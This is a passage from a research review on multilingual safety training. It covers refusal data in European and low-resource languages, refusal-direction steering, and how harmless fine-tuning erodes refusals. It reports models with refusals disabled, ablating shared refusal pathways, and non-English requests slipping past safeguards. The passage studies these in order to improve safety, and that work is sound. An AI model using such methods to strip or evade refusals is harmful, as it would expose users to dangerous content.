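Krasnodębska and colleagues built the RefusEU dataset from artificially generated harmful questions in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal marked as better and a compliant answer marked as worse. It has 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test questions per language. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had disabled, which made it easier to see the effect of the new training. Two classifiers labeled each reply as harmful or not, and a third model decided when the two disagreed.

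The table shows the average percentage of harmful replies. The higher-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Even these lower-resource languages have far more text online than most of the world's languages.

| Version | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
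|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's released model | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Refusals disabled | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Then trained on English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Or on the six higher-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Or on all except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Or on all 12 equally | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, English-only training removed about 87% of the harmful replies in the lower-resource languages, so most of the refusal behaviour transferred. The remaining rates varied by language, with harmful replies to 2.1% of Polish questions but 19.8% of Slovenian ones. Balanced training lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5%. The model's Slovenian was evidently good enough for it to refuse harmful questions, but English examples alone had not trained it to do so consistently.

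Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training gave the lowest rates for both models, but their figures for the 8-billion-parameter model contradict this. In the lower-resource languages, balanced training gave the highest rate of the four mixes, and English-only training did better.

Balanced training also used 12 times as much data as English-only training, so its advantage in the larger model might come from the amount of data. The run on six higher-resource languages used six times as much data as the English run, none of it in the lower-resource languages, but still reduced the rate in those languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. More data, or more varied data, therefore seems to help even in languages it does not include. Doubling the data by adding the lower-resource languages cut the rate to 0.8%, a much larger proportional drop, which suggests that coverage matters too. A run with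 2,889 examples spread over all 12 languages would separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the amount of data.

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the smaller model on one language at a time, using the same amount of data for each. English worked best. After English training, the model gave harmful replies to an average of 2.5% of questions across the 12 languages, compared with 3.5% after French and 20.8% after Latvian. For seven of the 11 other languages, English examples worked better than examples in the language itself. For example, the model gave harmful replies to 6.2% of Latvian questions after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

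The English training pairs may have been better. In a manual check of 100 examples per language, the answer marked as worse was actually dangerous in 93 of the English examples but only 63 of the Latvian ones. Pair quality cannot be the whole explanation, because the French count was also 63 and the French examples transferred nearly as well as the English ones.

### Safe replies in the wrong language

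The smaller model's good results after English-only training are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. Before this training, the model answered 84% of questions in the lower-resource languages in the language of the question. Afterwards it did so about half the time, and only 23% of the time in Slovak. With balanced training, the figure was 70%. A refusal in English counts as safe, so the model may have learned to answer harmful questions with a refusal in English rather than in Slovak.

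It had also become worse at ordinary tasks. Another model rated its answers to simple requests in the lower-resource languages, such as rephrasing a sentence, for correctness on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 2.1 before training, 1.7 after balanced training and 1.1 after English-only training. A model that can hardly rephrase a Slovak sentence is also less likely to give usable help with a crime in Slovak, so it may seem safer partly because it has become less capable.

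Neither problem explains the larger model's result. It answered almost every question in the right language whichever mix it was trained on, and its correctness scores in the lower-resource languages were similar after English-only training (3.5) and balanced training (3.3). Its drop from 9.1% to 0.8% is therefore the better evidence on whether English refusals are enough.

Training on a language's own refusals could also reduce the use of that language. After training on German alone, the smaller model answered only 17% of German questions in German, down from 88%. The DPO objective allows this to happen. For each pair of replies, training lowers

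$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_{\text{refusal}} - \Delta_{\text{harmful}}\right]\right),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in the log-probability of that reply since training began, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ was 0.1 in these experiments. Only the difference between the two changes matters. Suppose that the log-probability of a German refusal falls by 10 and that of the harmful German answer falls by 60. The loss then drops from 0.69 to 0.007, which looks like near-perfect learning, although the German refusal has become about 22,000 times less likely. The probability has to go to other replies, and an English refusal is a plausible candidate. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test this explanation.

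Safety and reply language are also separate in a finished commercial model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It gave harmful replies to at most 1.9% of questions in any of the 12 languages, the best result among the released models tested. But it almost always refused with the same English sentence, and only about 14% of its replies to questions in the lower-resource languages were in the language of the question. Refusing in English still withholds the harmful information, but it is a poor response to someone who asks about self-harm in Latvian and cannot read the answer.

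### Where the refusal signal is weak

Researchers can make a steering vector for refusals, called the refusal direction, by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. Strengthening or weakening it makes refusals more or less likely. A 2025 study of 14 languages concluded that this direction is practically universal, because a direction calculated in one well-protected language controlled refusals in the others.

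Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, and the model was poor at refusing harmful requests in it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The separation score in the table measures how distinctly harmful and harmless requests cluster inside the model. The maximum is 1, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap. The last column shows the effect of strengthening the English refusal signal inside the model.

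| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score | Not refused with a stronger English signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Strengthening the signal almost eliminated the failures in Belarusian, so the model could refuse Belarusian requests but did not always detect that they were harmful. In Bashkir and Tajik, the same change prevented only about half of the failures. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own, which would be expected if the model hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in those two languages.

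The number of speakers does not explain the ranking. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about five million, but Belarusian has more digital resources and closely resembles Russian. The high failure rates also overstate the danger, because Ivanova counted any reply that was not a refusal as a failure, even if it was confused or useless. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of requests but gave harmful answers to only 16%. The gap may be wider in languages the model writes badly. The study also covers only one model, and no native speaker checked the machine-translated test questions.

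Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the weakness more directly in four African languages. If $r_{\text{EN}}$ is the refusal direction in English and $r_\ell$ is the corresponding vector in language $\ell$, the share of the English signal that survives is

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{EN}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{EN}} \cdot r_{\text{EN}}}.$$

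If the English vector is (4, 0) and the Twi vector is (0.3, 3), the retained share is 1.2/16, or 7.5%. The two kinds of Twi request differ considerably inside the model, but mostly in a direction unrelated to English refusals.

These measurements come from the sixteenth layer of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 families. With directly translated requests, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. It was slightly negative in six of them, meaning that harmful requests moved the model's activity away from the English refusal direction. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, but Swahili's share was negative in the other two models. A language's resource level alone therefore does not determine the retained share.

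Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the translated requests with local expressions and settings. The two versions produced almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 (1 would mean identical directions). The vector depended much more on the language of a request than on its cultural phrasing.

Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most in layers 35 to 40, later than the layer used for the main comparison. A low retained share in one layer therefore does not prove that a language has no refusal signal. Oppong and colleagues also measured internal activity rather than replies, so their results do not show how often the models would have refused.

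Better-covered languages share more of the refusal mechanism. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced how neurons that contribute to refusals influence one another from layer to layer. They found that English and nine other languages share some of these pathways, and that languages with more overlap refuse more reliably. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 1.5% of requests in English, 12.5% in Chinese, 19.2% in Korean, 40.1% in Bengali and 48.6% in Swahili.

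Miao and colleagues disabled the shared pathways in Qwen3-8B to check that the overlap matters. The model's average rate of harmful replies outside English rose from 32.5% to 91.7%, while disabling the same number of random pathways left it at 32.3%. Refusals in the other languages evidently depend on the shared pathways, even though these are a small part of the network.

They then trained the pathways on refusals in English and other languages, leaving out one test language at a time. Across five languages, Gemma 2 9B's average rate of harmful replies in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. A model can therefore become safer in a language without safety examples in that language. But the training data included several languages besides English, so these results don't show whether English examples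 alone would be enough.

These results suggest that safety training, mostly in English, builds the mechanism for refusing, and that pretraining largely determines whether a request in another language activates it. For a language that a large model handles well, such as Slovenian, adding refusals in that language can remove most of the remaining failures. For Tajik or Bashkir, the model may first need more text in the language to represent requests clearly enough to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. This is a prediction, because no experiment here trained a model on refusals in those languages.

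### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, such as customer-service replies. Earlier research found that this can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the language of the data. They translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on each version. They then tested the models on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of the fine-tuning data.

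The largest relative change highlighted was in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after tuning in Portuguese. English tuning hardly changed its behaviour in English, so a developer who tuned and tested only in English would have seen little sign of the risk.

Other models behaved differently. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the three smallest models complied with, before and after tuning.

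| Model | Tuning language | Tested in English | Tested in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
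| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Hindi tuning made Llama more compliant with harmful requests in English but less compliant in Hindi. Qwen became less compliant everywhere, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have deteriorated. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in safety and changes in general ability across the six models. A model that still does well on a knowledge test may therefore refuse fewer harmful requests than it did before tuning.

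The size of the changes depends partly on the training settings, which were unusually strong. With a gentler setting, English tuning raised Gemma 3 1B's compliance in English to 44.1% instead of 65.5%. The larger models generally changed less than the smallest ones. Judging non-English replies also required translating them into English, which adds some error.

An automatic judge's ratings may reflect a model's new style of answering as well as harm. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, checked this with human readers. They tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A safety classifier then flagged 17.9% of its Korean replies to harmful requests, up from 5.2% before tuning. They detected no change in English.

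The Korean rate was just as high when the training data contained only English and Chinese, so Korean examples did not cause the rise. The rate also rose by 7 to 12 points in every run that used 600 examples in English, Korean or Chinese alone. Harmless English tuning can therefore lead the classifier to score replies in another language as less safe. Random changes of the same overall size to the model had no detectable effect, so the rise depends on what the model learned.

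Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read replies from one of the training runs without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found more harmful replies after tuning, with estimated rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. These were about 40% to 75% of the classifier's estimate for the same run, which was 14.1 points. One of the researchers also read replies and detected no clear rise. After tuning, the classifier also flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean replies to harmless prompts, which is further evidence that it was partly reacting to style. Similar exaggeration could affect other studies of safety after fine-tuning, since most rely on automatic judges.

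The results were different in Swahili, which was not in the training data. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 9.3 points after tuning, but the share of replies flagged as harmful hardly changed. The model may have replaced refusals with answers too vague to do harm. The classifier was also less reliable in Swahili, so it may have missed some harmful replies.

Nikkumbh and colleagues prevented most of the rise in the Korean flagged rate by adding 47 of the model's own earlier refusals, in English, Korean and Chinese, to the harmless data, each repeated five times. In the two runs they compared, the flagged rate in Korean was 6.2%, close to the original 5.2%. But the model also refused about 15% of harmless English prompts that merely sounded dangerous, up from 9.6% before any tuning. No human checked these replies, and a classifier that responds to the wording of refusals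 could overstate how well the added refusals worked.

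## How much non-English fine-tuning data closes the gap, and at what cost?

A few hundred non-English examples can be enough to make a model reply in the user's language. Improving its accuracy in that language usually takes thousands, and the benefit of adding more soon shrinks. If pretraining left the model weak in a language, a large gap with English usually remains after fine-tuning. Adding non-English data generally lowers English performance only slightly, and adding a second language sometimes improves it.

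### What 200 examples could fix

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, took 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 with Spanish ones, then another 200 with Russian ones, and so on through German, Chinese and French. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each version. The first replacement, only 6% of the data, made replies much more helpful in languages with a reasonable amount of pretraining text. These replies hardly improved after the second. Languages missing from the fine-tuning data gained about as much as those in it, and English replies did not get worse.

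Much of this result comes from how helpfulness was measured. Another model rated each reply from 1 to 6, but any reply in the wrong language automatically got a 1. Suppose a model's German replies deserve a 5, but it answers German prompts in German only 40% of the time. Its average score is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. If it always answered in German, its average would rise to 5 without any improvement in its German or its knowledge.

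Other tests support this reading. Fine-tuning on more languages did not consistently improve performance on multiple-choice commonsense questions or on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the language of the reply does not matter. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which Llama 2 had hardly seen in pretraining, the tuned model's replies were mostly nonsense, although software often classified them as the right language. The non-English data was therefore enough only to bring out a language the model could already write. This fits the later Command R experiment, in which SFT data that was 90% English kept nearly all replies in the right language.

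Chirkova and Nikoulina got replies mostly in the right language from English data alone by choosing the dataset and learning rate carefully. Kew and colleagues' conclusion that multilingual data was necessary is therefore too strong.

The number of languages seems to matter more than the number of examples. With the number of non-English examples fixed at 400, spreading them over more languages steadily raised the scores. Adding examples in the same languages helped less.

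### Adding one language, then nine

*English is Not All You Need* used 220 fine-tuning runs to test accuracy on two tasks. The tasks were school maths and API calling, in which the model turns a request into a software command whose names and values must all match the reference exactly. The runs combined 22 language mixtures with five base models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion.

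Each language's training set contained the same examples in translation, 10,000 for maths and about 3,000 for API calling. The table shows the median gains, in percentage points, from training on English plus one other language rather than on English alone.

| Language of the test | API calling | Maths | Comparisons in which two languages did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 | 87.5% |
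| Other non-English languages | +3.4 | +1.6 | 74.4% |
| English | +0.9 | +3.4 | 75.0% |

The win rates are less certain than they look. Each model had only one English-only run per task, which served as the baseline for four two-language runs. If that run turned out badly, the two-language runs would win all four comparisons. The confidence interval for English, 60% to 86%, assumes that the comparisons are independent, so it is probably too narrow.

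Accuracy generally rose or held steady as the number of languages increased to ten. Low-resource languages gained the most, while high-resource ones levelled off. The only clear decline was in the smallest model's accuracy on API calling, which peaked at four or five languages.

A regression over all the runs separates the benefit of including the test language from that of having more languages overall. Including the test language was worth 8.9 points. With $L$ training languages, the predicted gain over a single language was

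$$5.3\left(\sqrt{\frac{L}{10}} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}}\right)$$

points. This comes to about 0.7 points for two languages and 3.6 for ten. By this estimate, a developer who cares about Swahili gains more from adding Swahili than from adding nine other languages.

For some languages, though, training on a mix of other languages can replace training on the language itself. In the largest model of each family, training on nine other languages worked at least as well for Spanish and Japanese as training on English plus the test language. For Bengali and Swahili, it matched direct training in five of eight comparisons and fell short in the other three. The researchers conclude that distant, low-resource languages need examples of their own. Their Telugu results cannot test this directly because no mixture included Telugu. Refusals in the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed a similar need for language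 coverage.

### More languages, or just more training?

A developer can replace English examples with examples in other languages, as Kew and colleagues did, or add them to the English data. Replacing examples keeps the amount of training fixed but removes some English. Adding examples keeps all the English data but makes the training run longer, so any gain may come partly from the extra training.

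The 220-run study added second-language data to the English data, which also lengthened training, and its English-only runs were very short. On API calling, six passes through about 3,000 examples at a batch size of 512 gave only about 35 updates to the model. Adding a second language doubled that to about 71. The researchers considered six passes enough for every model to finish learning, but they did not check this by training a model on English for twice as long. Extra training could therefore explain part of the gain, particularly in English, where the second language added no new problems.

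*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* makes the missing comparison, although with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 English maths problems, then added either more English problems or translations of the original ones. The table shows average accuracy on 500 test problems in 11 languages.

| Training problems | English only | English plus translations |
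|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.2% | – |
| 2,000 | 55.8% | 57.9% (Russian) |
| 3,000 | 57.1% | 58.4% (Russian and French) |

Adding Russian translations of the English problems raised accuracy by 3.6 points, while adding the same number of new English problems raised it by 1.6. More data alone therefore accounted for about 44% of the gain, and about 70% of it when there were 3,000 problems. The translations did better at both sizes, even though they repeated problems already in the data. They also did better than different problems in another language, so seeing the same problem in two languages seems to help.

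Adding the first language improved results more than any later addition. A curve fitted to the later results rises only from about 57.8% with two languages to 59.4% with eight. Russian, Bengali, German and Chinese all worked about equally well as the first addition. The same pattern appeared when Chinese replaced English as the original training language, so the benefit does not depend on starting with English.

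Much of that first step came from learning to work in the user's language. The results in the table come from prompts that told the model which language to use. Without this instruction, the English-only model used the wrong language in 75.8% of its responses but solved 57.8% of the problems. The model trained on English and Russian used the wrong language in only 0.4% and solved 58.4%. The gain in accuracy was therefore 3.7 points with the instruction but only 0.6 without it, when the models could use English. Adding Russian mainly reduced the loss in accuracy from reasoning outside English. Training also rewarded responses in the language of the prompt, and the Russian problems made this reward more informative.

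### When thousands of examples are not enough

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested replacing some English training data with target-language data on newer and larger models. They fine-tuned "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options, for example to classify a request or flag harmful text. In these tasks, a model cannot lose points by replying in the wrong language. The training set always had 24,000 items, of which 0, 2,000 or 8,000 were in the target language and the rest in English. The table shows how far accuracy in each language fell below accuracy in English, in percentage points.

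| Items in the target language | Qwen3.8 27B, Tamil | Qwen3.8 27B, Swahili | Qwen3.8 27B, Thai | Gemma 4 31B, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 8,000 | 11.9 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

The first 2,000 Tamil items narrowed Qwen's gap by 5.7 points, and the next 6,000 by only 2.0. Per item, the first batch narrowed the gap more than eight times as much. Replacing a third of the English data did not noticeably reduce English accuracy.

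Even with 8,000 Tamil items, Qwen3.8's gap was more than twice as large as Gemma 4's with no Tamil items. Before tuning, the gap was already 21.4 points for Qwen3.8 and 3.9 for Gemma 4, so the English examples in this fine-tuning did not cause the difference. Du and colleagues found that training all of the model's parameters instead of a small adapter did not help either.

Results for a third model, Qwen3.5 27B, suggest that better fine-tuning might narrow the gap further. Its Tamil gap was 16.3 points before tuning and 9.6 after Du and colleagues used 12 times their usual amount of data. But two decision models that other developers built from it had an average gap of only 4.6 points. Those developers have not disclosed their training data, so it is unclear why the gap was smaller.

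English data still worked well for teaching some tasks. Adding English maths items to the fine-tuning data raised Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil maths from 55.7% to 84.3%, without any Tamil maths items. But adding English items on judging whether a passage is relevant to a query lowered Tamil accuracy on that task from 93.7% to 67.0%, while English accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

Changing the language of step-by-step reasoning took fewer examples per language. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on reasoning in English and translated reasoning in 44 other languages. Most of those languages had no more than 5,000 examples, but the mixture also included about 4.9 million ordinary instructions without reasoning, in 67 languages. The finished model reasoned in the language of the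 prompt more than 93% of the time on each of six benchmarks, without the language rewards that other developers have used.

Mofakhami and colleagues trained a second version on the same data but with all the reasoning in English. In languages other than English, the two versions scored within about three points of each other on five benchmarks. On difficult maths, accuracy was 18.6% with English reasoning and 11.1% with reasoning in the user's language. Reasoning in the user's language may therefore lower accuracy slightly on everyday questions but substantially on problems that need long calculations.

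In smaller experiments, training on ten languages made the model more likely to reason in languages for which it had seen no reasoning examples, and accuracy in the trained languages did not fall. The ten-language version also had up to ten times as many non-English reasoning examples as the versions with one added language, so the number of languages may not be the only cause.

### Translated or regenerated examples

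Most non-English fine-tuning data is translated from English. After translation, the answer to a request for exactly 50 words, or for a poem with a certain rhyme, may no longer fit the request. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) warns that direct translation can corrupt tasks that depend on the language and can pair a language with knowledge from another culture. It proposes adapting each example to the target language while preserving the task.

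The alternative to translation is to have a model write new examples directly in the target language. Baiamonte and colleagues used both methods for Multi-SFT, a collection of 502,818 examples in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. They translated general questions, scientific texts and tables, and generated new conversations, instructions with constraints, and safe answers to harmful requests. For summaries, they translated the documents and then had a model summarize them in the target language.

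Human reviewers approved 95% to 100% of the generated conversations, but only 72% to 89% of the generated instructions with constraints, some of which were incomplete or had answers that broke the constraints. Approval of the translated material was mostly above 85%, with a low of 76% for Spanish tables. Neither method was consistently better. Because the tasks differed and Baiamonte and colleagues did not compare the methods directly, the ratings do not show whether generating or translating data would work better for the same task.

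Replacing the original English datasets with Multi-SFT, which is about 31% English, raised the average score on multilingual tests in seven of nine models and lowered the average on English tests in seven of nine. The effect differed greatly between tests. The table shows the mean change across the nine models, calculated from the published scores.

| Tests | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Safety, multilingual | +15.5 |
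| Instructions with constraints, multilingual | +6.4 |
| Five other multilingual tests | +1.0 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (XQuAD), multilingual | −12.0 |
| The same test in English | −10.7 |
| Four other English tests | −0.5 |

The drop on XQuAD was nearly as large in English, so the language of the training data is unlikely to be the main cause. The new examples may have taught the models to give longer answers, which score lower on this test. The safety gain may also have little to do with language. One of the original datasets, AdvBench, pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, and Baiamonte and colleagues replaced those answers with safe ones. If the English baseline included the harmful answers, it would have trained the models to comply with harmful requests. The modest gains on the other tests are therefore a better guide to what multilingual data contributed.

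Translated training data can also make a model's writing less natural. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that models tuned on translated instructions develop weaker preferences for idiomatic language. Kew and colleagues found no significant difference between translated examples and examples people wrote in the target language, but they measured helpfulness, not style. Using model-generated text instead does not entirely avoid the problem. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found traces of translated style in model-written text in every language it tested, with more in languages other than English.

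Translated tests can make any of these methods look more successful than it is. Du and colleagues gave 25 decision models the same reading questions in two Tamil translations. The models scored 15.3 points lower than in English on the human translation, but only 6.2 points lower on a language model's translation.

### What fine-tuning cannot supply

Some gains that look like transfer between languages come from learning the format of a test. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects. They tested the models on Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese, which are related to Arabic, and on Japanese, Korean and French, which are not. The models had to choose one of four options for each question without writing anything first.

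OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b improved from 45.3% to 78.8% on average. Its score rose by 33 points in French and 22 in Amharic, so the gain did not depend on how closely a language is related to Arabic. Models that had done well before training hardly improved. Without Arabic fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b reached 86.3% when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer. It must already have been able to read most of the passages, and the fine-tuning mainly helped it answer in the required way.

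The exception was Amharic, the lowest-resource language tested, where the model reached only 52% after fine-tuning and 61% with written reasoning, compared with 91% and 96% in French. Better use of the format could not make up for the model's weak Amharic. Haj Ahmed and colleagues used only 100 questions per language and one kind of test, so knowledge might transfer more clearly in other tasks.

Learning the answer format probably also explains some of the improvement over the untuned models in the 220-run study, because API calls must follow a precise format. It cannot fully explain why tuning on two languages worked better than tuning on one, since the models tuned only on English learned the same format.

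If a base model lacks knowledge or fluency, it has to get them from more text. In further pretraining, a developer continues training an existing model on next-token prediction, using text in the target language, and then usually fine-tunes it again. Takase and Honda tested several models that Japanese developers had adapted this way. The table lists three of them below the models they started from.

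| Model | Maths in Japanese | Maths in English | Knowledge about Japan (JAQKET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.2 | 78.8 | 27.5 |
| → Swallow 8B | 60.0 | 76.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | 76.0 | 87.2 | 49.9 |
| → ABEJA 32B | 32.8 | 90.8 | 70.5 |
| → ELYZA 32B | 69.2 | 61.6 | 61.7 |

All three learned far more about Japan than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples could plausibly teach. But this training also risks weakening other skills. Of the two Qwen versions, ABEJA's lost more than half of its score on maths in Japanese, and ELYZA's lost over 25 points in English.

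Further pretraining also takes much more compute than fine-tuning. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024), the report on the first Swallow models, found the largest gain in the first 20 billion tokens, with smaller gains continuing to about 100 billion. Each run by Kew and colleagues processed at most about 131 million tokens, so the first 20 billion alone is roughly 150 times as many.

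The Swallow report presented further pretraining as the better route because its models scored 8.4 to 17.4 points higher on average than Japanese models trained from scratch. Takase and Honda dispute that it is more efficient. In their logarithmic trend for knowledge about Japan, the adapted models followed roughly the same line as models trained from scratch. Each doubling of the computing used on Japanese text produced about the same improvement by either route, which suggests that English pretraining did not reduce the computing needed to learn about Japan.

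A developer can still save money by starting from a free model. Takase and Honda found that Japanese scores in maths and general reasoning tracked total training compute, including what the original developer had used on English. Further pretraining keeps most of that benefit if it does not damage the model, while a developer starting from scratch has to pay for that compute again. The trend for knowledge about Japan explains only 57% of the variation between models, which different companies built in different ways, and it covers one language and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Japanese also has plenty of text online, whereas 20 billion tokens may not exist for many low-resource languages.
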